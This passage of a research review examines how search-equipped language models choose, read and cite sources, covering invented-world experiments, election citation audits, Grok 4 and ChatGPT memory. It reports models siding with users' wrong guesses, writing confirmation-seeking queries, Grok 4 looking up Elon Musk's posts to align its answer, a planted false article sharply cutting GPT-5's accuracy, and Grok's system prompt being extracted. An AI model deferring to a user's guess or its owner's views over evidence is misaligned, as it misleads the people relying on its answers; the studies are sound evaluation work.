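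Amirshahi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests assume retrieval has already happened. In another test, a ranking program searched their whole collection and selected the ten passages it ranked highest for each question. For the general health questions, deliberately misleading documents made up about 77% of the collection but supplied about 94% of the selected passages. GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral questions fell to 13.0%, even though the collection contained helpful documents for every question.

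A model's preferences among documents can affect its answer only if the search returns documents that differ. GPT-4o's slight preference for left-leaning outlets would not affect which sources it chose if every page it received came from right-leaning outlets. To learn how often search results give a model such a choice, researchers have to let it run its own searches.

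## Experiments in which models do their own searching

When a model searches the live web, researchers can't tell exactly what it missed because they have no list of everything it could have found. Xiao and Yu avoided this problem by inventing the documents. They tested ten models in 1,000 small fictional worlds and logged every query, result, opened page and answer.

### How the invented worlds work

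A program builds each world by filling templates with made-up names, dates and relationships. One world has 20 documents and the question "Who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003?" Three documents support the correct answer (Ines Ashdown), two support a wrong answer (Maren Morrow), and 15 are irrelevant. The program records which answer each document supports, so nobody has to judge that afterwards. The symposium is made up, so the models can't have learned about it in training.

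The documents are typically 17 or 18 words long. The model gets a keyword search tool, which returns up to three titles with nine-word extracts, and a tool that opens one document in full. Each time the model searches or opens a document counts towards a fixed limit, and it has to answer once it reaches that limit. Another model grades the answer as correct, incorrect or no choice.

Each test changes one thing, such as the order of the results, and compares a model with itself in the same worlds. Xiao and Yu tested five Claude models, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna and Sol), and three models from Chinese companies: Qwen3-Next, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. One of the Claude models, Fable 5, often returned empty responses, so the tables below omit it.

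### Changing which page comes first

For the order test, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results. It always contained one document supporting the right name, one supporting the wrong name and one irrelevant document. Only the order of the first two changed. The model could make three tool calls in total. If *p* is the percentage of worlds in which it gave the wrong name,

order effect = *p*(wrong document first) − *p*(right document first)

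The last two columns of the table cover only the trials with the wrong document first.

| Model | Order effect (points) | Made no choice | Opened a correct document | Wrong name after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% | 88% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% | 95% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% | 83% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% | 29% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% | 99% | 41% |
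| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% | 97% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 53% | 80% | 22% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 89% | 96% | 4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21% | 91% | 66% |

All nine models gave the wrong name more often when its document came first. GLM-5 showed the smallest effect, but it refused to choose in 89% of trials, so the effect could hardly have been much larger.

Xiao and Yu also gave the models the full text of all five relevant documents, without having them search, and put either a correct or an incorrect one first. The order effect almost disappeared. It was at most one point in every model except Qwen3-Next, where it was 7.5 points. Order may still have affected whether models chose an answer. When Luna wasn't correct, it nearly always declined to choose, and it was correct in 141 of 200 worlds with a correct document first and 125 with an incorrect one first, though a difference of that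 size could be due to chance.

The limit on tool calls could explain why order matters more during a search. A model that searches once can open two documents before it has to answer, but a model that searches twice can open only one and will probably pick the top result. Opus 5's results fit this explanation well. It opened a correct document in only 29% of trials and never gave the wrong name after doing so, but it gave the wrong name in 43% of the remaining trials. In an early version of the test, models could exceed the limit by making several calls at once, and Opus 5's order effect was only 7.0 points. After Xiao and Yu enforced the limit, the effect rose to 36.0 points. No other model's effect changed by more than 8 points.

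Most of the other models usually opened a correct document, but several still gave the wrong name. The limit may have affected them differently. After one search and two openings, a model had read at most one document for each name and had no calls left to open another. Models that received all the text could see that three documents supported the right name and only two the wrong one. The two conditions therefore differ in both the balance of evidence and whether the model had to search. Xiao and Yu warn that the full-text condition is a reference point, not a matched test of order.

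Models can also stop early when they have plenty of calls left. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four much larger fictional worlds, with 15,476 articles in total, and allowed up to 100 rounds of tool use. They then added one plausible false article at the top of the first results page. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could have found the truth by searching further. It made an average of 6.6 tool calls with the false article and 6.5 without it, so it barely searched more when the evidence conflicted. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though they answered only a small sample of the questions.

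Shah and Ozgur tested the false article only at the top of the list, so their experiment measures the effect of adding it, not of moving it to the top. The same article in fifth place might have had as large an effect. Models also do not always favour the top of a list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that when the list was in random order, most models showed little position bias and humans showed more.

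### Starting from a wrong guess

Users often include a guess in their question. In another set of worlds, Xiao and Yu asked questions such as who wrote the (fictional) Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In one condition the user added a wrong guess, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and asked the model to check. Three documents supported Corvane and three supported the correct author, and the model could make up to eight tool calls.

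The wrong guess had no detectable effect on the accuracy of Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The other six models lost 15.2 to 43.5 points, and the logs show where each of the six went wrong. In the table, "counter-evidence" means a document supporting the correct author, and each pair of figures gives the percentage without the guess, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Gave the wrong name after opening it |
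|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 |

Luna and Sol mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. When they did retrieve it, they nearly always opened it and seldom repeated the guess. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved it but left it unopened. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened it about as often as before, or slightly less often, but were more likely to side with the user anyway. Scoring only the final answers would have shown that all six models did worse, but not that the causes differed.

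Luna's queries explain much of its failure. The wrong name appeared in 14% of its queries when the user offered no guess and 79% when the user did. A keyword search for "Maren Corvane" favours documents that mention her, so the results seem to confirm the guess. Xiao and Yu say they can't tell whether Luna was looking for support or just copying a name that looked useful. Leung and Urminsky found that people's queries also tend to lean towards what they already believe.

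*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why evidence gathered in this way is misleading. A reader who sees new evidence *d* should update their belief in a hypothesis *h* according to

new belief in *h* ∝ (probability of *d* if *h* is true) × (old belief in *h*)

This works if *d* is a fair sample of the evidence. If someone collected *d* assuming *h* was true, the reasoning is circular, and the reader becomes more confident without learning anything. The paper applies this to people whose chatbots agree with them too readily, but a model that searches for a user's guess by name can become overconfident in the same way.

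When the user guessed the correct author, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points. Models may have learned to rely on users' suggestions because users are often right, but Xiao and Yu say their results can't distinguish this reliance from confirmation bias or sycophancy.

A model's own earlier searches can also keep it from switching to a better line of search. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten search steps that led to a dead end and measured how often they later switched to a productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched every time when given no record, 87% of the time after ten irrelevant steps, and 23.5% of the time after ten dead-end steps. Seven other models were 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to switch after the dead-end steps than after the irrelevant ones. In "deep research" products, one-sided early queries might similarly influence many later ones.

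### The same failures with real documents

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested two models, Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, on questions that require several steps to answer. The researchers recorded a wrong answer that each model gave without searching, then put that answer into the conversation as a guess. The model then searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 real documents.

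The guess made both models more likely to give that wrong answer (from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5, and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron). Accuracy fell slightly for Qwen3.5, from 29% to 26%, and rose for Nemotron, from 13% to 19%. Even without the guess, the models were usually wrong or gave no usable answer, so the guess seems mostly to have changed how they failed.

In a smaller experiment, with about 25 questions per model, Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. The models opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of these trials, even though they had up to 20 rounds of tool use. Putting the key passage directly into the model's context raised accuracy by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 points for Nemotron, compared with ordinary searching. But in 19 of 51 such trials, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit and gave no answer.

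The way a user expresses a guess also affects accuracy. In a separate test without searching, four models received passages containing the answer. When the user claimed to be certain of a wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron, 12.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 3.5 or less for Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma. On questions that gpt-oss no longer answered correctly, it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

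### Telling models to look for the other side

Xiao and Yu tested two extra instructions on six models that had received a wrong guess. One was to search for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the model had seen. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Effect of the wrong guess | Search for contrary evidence | Read both sides |
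|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | -43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | -42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | -34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | -21.5 | -10.5 | -12.5 |
| GLM-5 | -21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | -1.0 | -2.0 |

Telling models to search for contrary evidence repaired almost all of the damage in Sol. Telling them to read both sides helped less in every model that improved, perhaps because that instruction applies only to answers the model has already come across. If a search returns documents for only one name, a model can follow the instruction without finding the other name.

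GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate although it opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often. It was already opening the right documents, so the instruction must have affected what it did after reading them. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7.0 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate, though some of that loss could be added caution, because a refusal to choose does not count as correct. How often a model opens counter-evidence is therefore a poor measure of whether such an instruction has worked.

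Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found a similar pattern in a task without search. A model sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and has to work out the rule they follow by proposing other triples and being told whether each one fits. Models often proposed triples that fitted their current guess, although triples that didn't fit it would have been more informative. Telling them to consider opposites or counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

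Those averages match the six models that reasoned before answering. The five that answered directly succeeded on average 19% of the time without help, 25% when they had to construct opposites, and 13% when they had to track a rule and its complement at the same time. An instruction that helps a strong reasoning model may therefore confuse a weaker one.

Xiao and Yu tested their instructions only on wrong guesses. If a user's guess is right, the instructions would make the model look for evidence against a true answer, and MiniMax's results suggest that this could do harm. Developers can't know in advance which users are right, so they would need to test both right and wrong guesses before adding such an instruction to a product.

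### Signals about who is asking

A query can also reveal something about the person behind it. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes what a search returns. They used about 17,000 news articles that AllSides had grouped by story, with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles on each. A model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning query about the same story from the same angle.

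On a proposed rise in the US minimum wage, for example, one query asked whether it was a fair way to reduce inequality and lift people out of poverty. The other asked whether it would distribute job losses unfairly. Tang and colleagues ran the queries through five retrievers that compare meaning and one, BM25, that matches words. If the top ten results contain *R* right-leaning and *L* left-leaning articles,

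lean = (*R* − *L*) / 10

Every retriever returned articles that leaned further right for right-leaning queries than for left-leaning ones. The gap ranged from 0.023 for two open models to 0.045 for OpenAI's retriever. These gaps are small. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so they are equivalent to one such replacement in every four to nine searches.

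The gaps were larger for real questions. Tang and colleagues took 2,552 questions from two Reddit forums and used models to classify each writer as liberal or conservative from the rest of the post. Among relevant results, the gap was between 0.069 and 0.195. But liberals and conservatives ask about different subjects, which may explain some of this gap.

Tang and colleagues argue that the retrievers respond to political identity itself, not just to vocabulary. They scored how partisan each query's words were and found that most of the gap in the paired test remained after they adjusted for this score. But the adjustment can't have removed the whole effect of vocabulary, because 0.038 of the 0.043 gap remained for BM25, which can only match words. The paired queries also ask for different information, and a retriever that returns articles about job losses to someone who asked about job losses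 is working as intended. The experiment shows that partisan questions get slightly more partisan results, but it is weaker evidence that retrievers respond to the asker's political identity.

Success is easier to judge in the second half of the study, because each health question had a doctor's reply that the retriever should find. Tang and colleagues compared questions in White Mainstream English with versions rewritten to include features of African American Language. They scored each search as 1/*r*, where *r* is the position of the correct reply, so first place scores 1 and fourth place 0.25. The average score was 0.023 to 0.051 lower for the rewritten questions. The rewriting program garbled some words, which probably exaggerated the gap. Real questions in the two varieties showed gaps of 0.034 to 0.091, but they came from different patients with different complaints.

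These tests sent the question straight to the retriever. A model that writes its own query could remove or preserve the signals. Having a model translate real questions into mainstream English improved results for three retrievers but made no detectable difference for the other three. Finding out how much of a user's wording commercial assistants keep in their queries would require logs from real products.

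Information about the user can also affect which search results a model cites. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models questions about the 2026 American midterm elections and fixed the search results in advance. Some models also received a short "memory" about the user. A memory that the user preferred a particular publisher made the model 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to include that publisher among its first three citations. Memories that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media moved citations to the right, and the memory about distrust increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points. Because the search results were the same in every condition, the memories must have affected which sources the models selected.

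### From invented names to political and moral questions

Hagar's results make it plausible that starting conditions also affect searches about politics, but the effect sizes from the invented worlds probably don't carry over to political topics. A model has no prior view about who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium, but it may have a strong default position on abortion or nuclear power. That default could make a user's guess less influential if they conflict and reinforce the guess if they agree.

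Retrieval may also work differently on the web than in Xiao and Yu's worlds, where a search for one person's name tends to miss documents about the other. Writers on the web usually mention the claims they reject, so a one-sided query can still return pages from the other side, as it did in Wan and colleagues' searches. The kind of failure seen in Luna and Sol may therefore be rarer on well-covered political subjects, but it could be just as common where each side has its own vocabulary, as with the "engineered famine" story.

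How an order effect shows up also depends on the form of the answer. When an answer can present both sides, the order might only change which argument comes first or gets more space. A stance score could detect this change, which would not show up in a count of wrong answers.

A moral question may have no wrong answer for a user to suggest. A researcher could instead have one user suggest that the country should build more nuclear reactors and another suggest that it should not, then compare the model's two answers. The researcher could still check the logs to see whether the model retrieved and opened pages on the other side. But reading those pages and keeping its original position would not necessarily be an error, because a model can read a good argument against nuclear power and still have sound reasons to find the case for it stronger.

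## What deployed assistants search for and cite

Researchers can also study search in the products that people use. They can't control the documents there and often see only part of the process, but they learn what models look up about real politics and which pages the models cite.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok* (2025), reproduced this at the first attempt with a newly bought account. Willison asked who the model supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict" and then sent this query to the social network X:

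from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)

The first part of the query restricts the results to Musk's own posts. The two searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel". The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported that Grok ran similar searches for questions about abortion, US immigration and the First Amendment, but not for a question about the best type of mango.

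When another user asked the same question, Grok instead searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". The different queries may have caused the opposite answers, but a model can also answer the same question differently by chance, so two runs are weak evidence.

The system prompt, which Willison got Grok to print, did not mention Musk. For controversial questions, it instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides, which a search of one person's posts does not do. Willison's best guess was that Grok can identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it searches for Musk's view when asked for its own. Grok's response to a small change in wording is consistent with this guess. When Willison asked who "one" should support, Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, then wrote a long comparison of both sides instead of the single word he had requested.

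xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. According to the company, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the system prompt requiring answers to come from the model's "independent analysis". The prompt had already mentioned, two days earlier, that a fix to the underlying model was in the works.

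The log is good evidence of what Grok searched for, because Grok ran that query, but it is weaker evidence of why Grok gave that answer. Grok might have chosen "Israel" anyway, and testing this would require repeating the question many times with Musk's posts removed from the results.

### Searches before the 2026 midterms

A handful of logs can show that a model sometimes writes a certain kind of query, but not how often. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) collected far more logs for *Inside AI's election news diet*, in the research newsletter Free Systems. On each of the 18 days before the American elections of November 2026, they asked five models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five a day from each model on each race.

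Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and mostly searched for the candidates' positions, while Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote. These figures don't show what the answers left out, because a general search about a race can return pages that describe the candidates' policies.

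The models also cited different kinds of sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind. More than half of its citations went to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls. Among news outlets, GPT cited the Associated Press (AP) most, Claude cited Yahoo, Gemini cited PBS and Grok cited the New York Times. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on outcomes such as election results, more often than any site that combines polls.

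None of these differences is a partisan lean in itself. Campaign sites are one-sided by design, but an answer that uses both candidates' sites can still be balanced. It may be less balanced if one candidate's site has detailed policies and the other's has little more than a donation form.

Even for an identical question on a single day, two models usually had fewer than a tenth of their sources in common. Some of this difference may be chance, since the same model can find different pages each time it runs. But Yang's audit of news citations, which used real users' questions from 2025, suggests that chance is not the main reason. Yang compared how often models cited each news outlet, using a score that equals 1 when two models cite the outlets in identical proportions. Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while pairs from different companies scored between 0.11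 and 0.58.

People who ask different assistants about an election get answers based on largely different material. To find out whether the models or their search services cause the difference, researchers have to change the search service while keeping the model the same, as a Free Systems study of a Japanese election did.

### The outlets that assistants cite

Yang's data came from a website where people ask two search-equipped models their own questions and compare the answers. The data include more than 65,000 answers from 12 models, with 366,087 citations, 9% of which were to news outlets. The table describes those news citations.

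| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share going to the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centre outlets | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Yang's text gives the centre figures for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but the percentages then don't add up to 100.

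The Gini index measures how unequally the models spread their citations. If *n* outlets receive *x*₁ to *x*ₙ citations, with an average of *m*, then

Gini = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all ordered pairs of outlets) / (2*n*²*m*)

The Gini index is 0 when every outlet receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one outlet receives nearly all of them. For example, four outlets with 7, 1, 1 and 1 citations have a Gini index of 0.45.

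Yang found that Perplexity cited left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones, and the ratio was higher for the other two companies. Yang describes this as a pronounced liberal bias, but most citations went to outlets that Yang's scale places in the centre. These include CNN, the Guardian and the New York Times, though Makhortykh and colleagues counted the New York Times as left-leaning. Most of the questions were also about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, so the results show little about how models handle contested subjects.

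In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user preferred one, neither the political lean nor the quality of the outlets had a detectable effect on the user's choice. A company that tuned its product to user ratings would therefore get little warning that its sources were slanted.

On average, the sources cited by AI search products lean about as far left as those cited by two ordinary search engines, Google and Bing. Zhang and colleagues scored cited sites with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, converted to a scale from -1 (left) to +1 (right). The average was -0.05 for Google and -0.12 for Bing, and the six AI products ranged from -0.06 for ChatGPT to -0.13 for Grok.

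For a week in May 2025, Minici and colleagues asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics, including the Gaza war and sea-level rise, and compared the outlets the models returned with those in Google News. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned outlets somewhat further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned outlets slightly further to the left. These results are compatible with Yang's, because a list of outlets can lean left and still be to the right of Google News.

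The political lean of cited sources can also reverse in another country. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined an Icelandic service's citations and matched 153 of them to outlets in a national survey of media use. Of these, 57% were to outlets with right-leaning audiences. In 287 answers, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

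The sources a model cites sometimes appear to lean politically because of the claims used in the test. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a study of how well models judge political claims, including claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already reviewed. Between 44% and 59% of answers from OpenAI's search models linked directly to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, which was about as relevant a page as a model could find. PolitiFact has a perfect reliability score and a political score of about -0.3, so the models' sources appeared to lean left.

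### Concentration and credibility

Audits have produced conflicting results on whether AI products narrow the range of sources. Minici and colleagues counted an average of 19.8 outlets per topic on Google News, compared with 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini averaged 15.2, which was not reliably different from Google's figure. Zhang and colleagues found that sources were less concentrated in the AI products they studied, which had Gini indices between 0.76 and 0.86, than in Google (0.87) or Bing (0.89). In their data, 37% of the sites appeared only in AI answers.

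Zhang and colleagues counted every kind of website across nearly 56,000 queries, while Minici and colleagues counted the outlets in lists of ten news articles. A product can cite few sites in each answer and still cite a wide variety over thousands of answers. The number of sources behind a single answer matters more to its stance than the variety across all answers.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared citations from seven AI systems with the traffic that news sites receive. It measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which halves when the number of equally sized outlets doubles. AI citations were between 1.23 and 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic. For example, if a country's traffic were as concentrated as it would be with 20 equal outlets, AI citations would be as concentrated as with 10 to 16.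 The AI systems also tended to cite a country's state-controlled media more when users wrote in that country's language, so the language of a question can change whose account of a dispute the reader gets.

Most audits find that assistants seldom cite disreputable sites, but the ratings don't cover every site. Yang had quality scores for only 81% of news citations, and new or obscure sites are the most likely to lack one. The unrated sites may include partisan sites posing as local news. In an audit described in Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), seven chatbots cited such sites in nearly half of the election answers.

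A product's average credibility can also depend on how a single site is rated. In Zhang and colleagues' data, Wikipedia, which scored -0.9 on a scale from -10 to +10, accounted for nearly a third of all citations of rated sites. For Gemini the share was 41%, which helps explain why it had the lowest average credibility of the six products. If Wikipedia were rated higher, the products might rank quite differently.

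Averages can also hide a few bad answers. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak et al., 2026) tested four assistants on 100 claims about subjects that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, and GPT-4o cited more non-credible ones on sensitive topics. Qwen Chat generally avoided non-credible sources, but when an answer did cite one, about 60% of that answer's factual content rested on such sources.

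The kinds of sources an assistant cites don't seem to stay the same, so an audit from one year is a poor guide to what a product will cite the next. In May 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned more government sites than the other models or Google News, including those of the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, while GPT-4o mini returned almost only news. In the 2026 Senate study, GPT cited government sites and Claude relied on news. The two studies asked different questions and tested different model versions, and either difference could explain the reversal.

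### Pages read and pages cited

Auditors often use citations because they are visible and plentiful. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on an audit of seven products that collected 1,571,181 citations from 151,872 answers, about ten per answer. But a model may have read many pages that it didn't cite.

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) measured this gap in about 14,000 answers to real users' questions, which came from the same website as Yang's data. For each answer, the researchers calculated

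attribution gap = relevant pages visited − pages cited

Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. Gemini and GPT-4o were both equipped with search, but the logs contained no sign that the model had fetched anything from the web for 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's. On identical questions, models gave between 1.9 and 4.5 more citations for every ten additional pages they visited, depending on the model.

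GPT-4o appeared to cite nearly everything it read. The researchers doubt this, because some of its citations led to pages missing from its log. They suspect that OpenAI removed most of the uncited pages from the log before releasing it. If so, GPT-4o was the hardest product to check, but an auditor who trusted the log would have thought it was the most open about its sources.

An audit of citations covers the sources readers can check, but it can give a misleading picture of what shaped the answer. For example, a model might read five pages in favour of nuclear power and five against, then cite three of the favourable ones. Its sources would look one-sided, although it had read both cases. Another model might read ten favourable pages and one critical page, then cite one of each and look balanced.

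Models may also use some sources regularly without crediting them. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* (2026), a summary by one of the researchers, describes a study of ChatGPT's searches about leading politicians in the United States and Europe. ChatGPT repeatedly opened Wikipedia but rarely cited it, so Wikipedia may influence its answers more than the citations suggest. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate its sources, it usually called Wikipedia untrustworthy. Other audits find Wikipedia cited often. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search on voters' questions, and 12.3% of the 3,481 links went to Wikipedia.

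### Different causes, same citations

Even a complete list of the pages a model read would not show what caused a slant. In Yang's data, OpenAI's models gave 35% of their news citations to two agencies, Reuters and the AP. OpenAI may have trained its models to prefer news agencies, or its search service may rank them highly. Other publishers may have blocked OpenAI's crawler, or users may have asked about breaking news, which agencies often report first.

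Business agreements are another possible cause. OpenAI had content deals with several publishers near the top of its list, including the AP, the Financial Times, Axios and Time. But it also had one with the Guardian, which received only 0.6% of the news citations, so a deal evidently doesn't guarantee prominence. Yang still found differences between companies after adjusting for the topic and type of question, so users' questions probably don't explain all of the variation. Yang acknowledges that the adjustment can't distinguish between the remaining causes.

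RÚV's absence from the citations in Iceland is just as hard to explain. The broadcaster might have blocked the crawler, the search engine might have ranked its pages too low, or the model might have chosen other results. The list of citations would look the same in each case, but the remedy would differ. For example, telling the model to use the public broadcaster wouldn't help if the index didn't contain its pages.

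Observation also can't show whether the sources changed the answer. If a model that already favours nuclear power cites mostly favourable pages, the pages may have shaped its answer, or it may have selected pages that agreed with it. The citations and the stance would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to run an experiment, such as changing the pages the model retrieves and checking whether its answer changes.

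### One account with memory on and off

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), tested ChatGPT with its memory, which draws on a user's earlier conversations. The test involved 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last four days before the midterms. A browser extension used each person's own account to ask political questions, such as where the candidates stood on corporate corruption or who to vote for if the cost of living mattered most.

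ChatGPT answered every question four times for each user, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored each answer from -3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which setting had produced it. The repeated answers matter because ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same reply twice. The researchers could therefore subtract the ordinary variation:

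effect of memory = average gap between "on" and "off" answers − average gap between two "off" answers

The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, which by the same conversion is about 0.03 on a scale from -1 to +1. In experiments by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, loaded wording moved closed-book answers more than ten times as far. The two scales measure different things, but memory's average effect on these questions was clearly small. It may still matter, because ChatGPT has more than a billion users and none of them would notice a slight tilt in an answer.

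The slant was rarely explicit. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. CITP found no substantial difference in tone or sources between the two settings and suggests that the slant came from what the answers emphasized. On this evidence, an answer's slant can change while its sources stay the same, which an audit of citations would miss.

The evidence that sources stay unchanged is preliminary and not conclusive. Such a small shift in slant might come with a change in sources too small to detect among 160 people. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes a passage from the project reporting that answers with memory differed significantly in structure, including in their citations of government websites. The test may also understate the total effect of personalization, because ChatGPT often still has access to a user's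 name and approximate location in the "off" answers.

Hagar's invented memories changed the sources even when the search results were fixed, and other experiments have also found that information about a user changes the sources. *AI Pandering* reports that ChatGPT and Grok recommended different news sources to simulated users who revealed their politics indirectly over a long conversation. However, Minici and colleagues found no significant change in their results when they described the reader as left- or right-wing, rich or poor, young or old, or male or female.

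Because the same accounts answered under both settings, CITP can attribute the shift in slant to memory with some confidence, which no audit of citations alone could do. The stage at which memory acts is still unknown. ChatGPT may have written different queries and cited similar pages, or it may have run the same searches and interpreted the results differently. If OpenAI released full logs of ChatGPT's queries under both settings, they would help decide between these explanations.

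## Studies that change the search layer and keep the model

Researchers can separate the influence of a model from the influence of its search service by giving the same model a different search engine, or by switching search off. Two 2026 studies did this, one about Iran and one about a Japanese election. In both, changing the search layer cast doubt on the researchers' first explanation of their results.

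### The wrong search engine

*The engine behind the answer*, published in August 2026 by the online publication Gazzetta, replaced an audit that had gone wrong. Earlier that year, Gazzetta and its partner Factnameh, a Persian fact-checking site, had sent 48 prompts about Iranian politics to six models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. They left OpenRouter's web search on the default setting.

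They believed they were comparing how each model finds pages. But according to OpenRouter's documentation, the default setting uses native search only for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and xAI. Every other model gets its results from Exa, an American search company. Two of the six models, DeepSeek and Mistral, had therefore been using Exa. Gazzetta had credited DeepSeek with "distinct, pre-packaged source libraries" and speculated about Chinese search indexes, which DeepSeek had never used. DeepSeek's own developer service offered no web search.

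Gazzetta withdrew all its claims about how DeepSeek and Mistral retrieve pages. According to Gazzetta, nothing in OpenRouter's interface reveals the substitution. OpenRouter's current documentation does state the rule, but the service converts every engine's results to the same format, so the answers give little sign of which engine supplied the pages.

The same mistake is still easy to make. For the new audit, Gazzetta chose a setting that requires native search and returns an error if the model has none. OpenRouter is now replacing that search tool, and in the newer tool the setting with the same name switches to Exa instead of returning an error. The newer tool's default also sends Gemini to Exa, although Google has its own search. Under the older tool's default setting, a filter to exclude one partisan site from Gemini's results would have switched Gemini from Google to Exa. With OpenAI's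 native search, the tool would have ignored the filter without warning.

### The same questions with two kinds of search

The new audit kept the original 36 Persian prompts, and Gazzetta added 12 in English for comparison. The Persian prompts cover six topics, including the 2022 protests, the nuclear programme and the hijab. Each topic has six prompts. One is neutral, one is about the future, two use the vocabulary of the government or the opposition, and two are about whether one side's claim is true.

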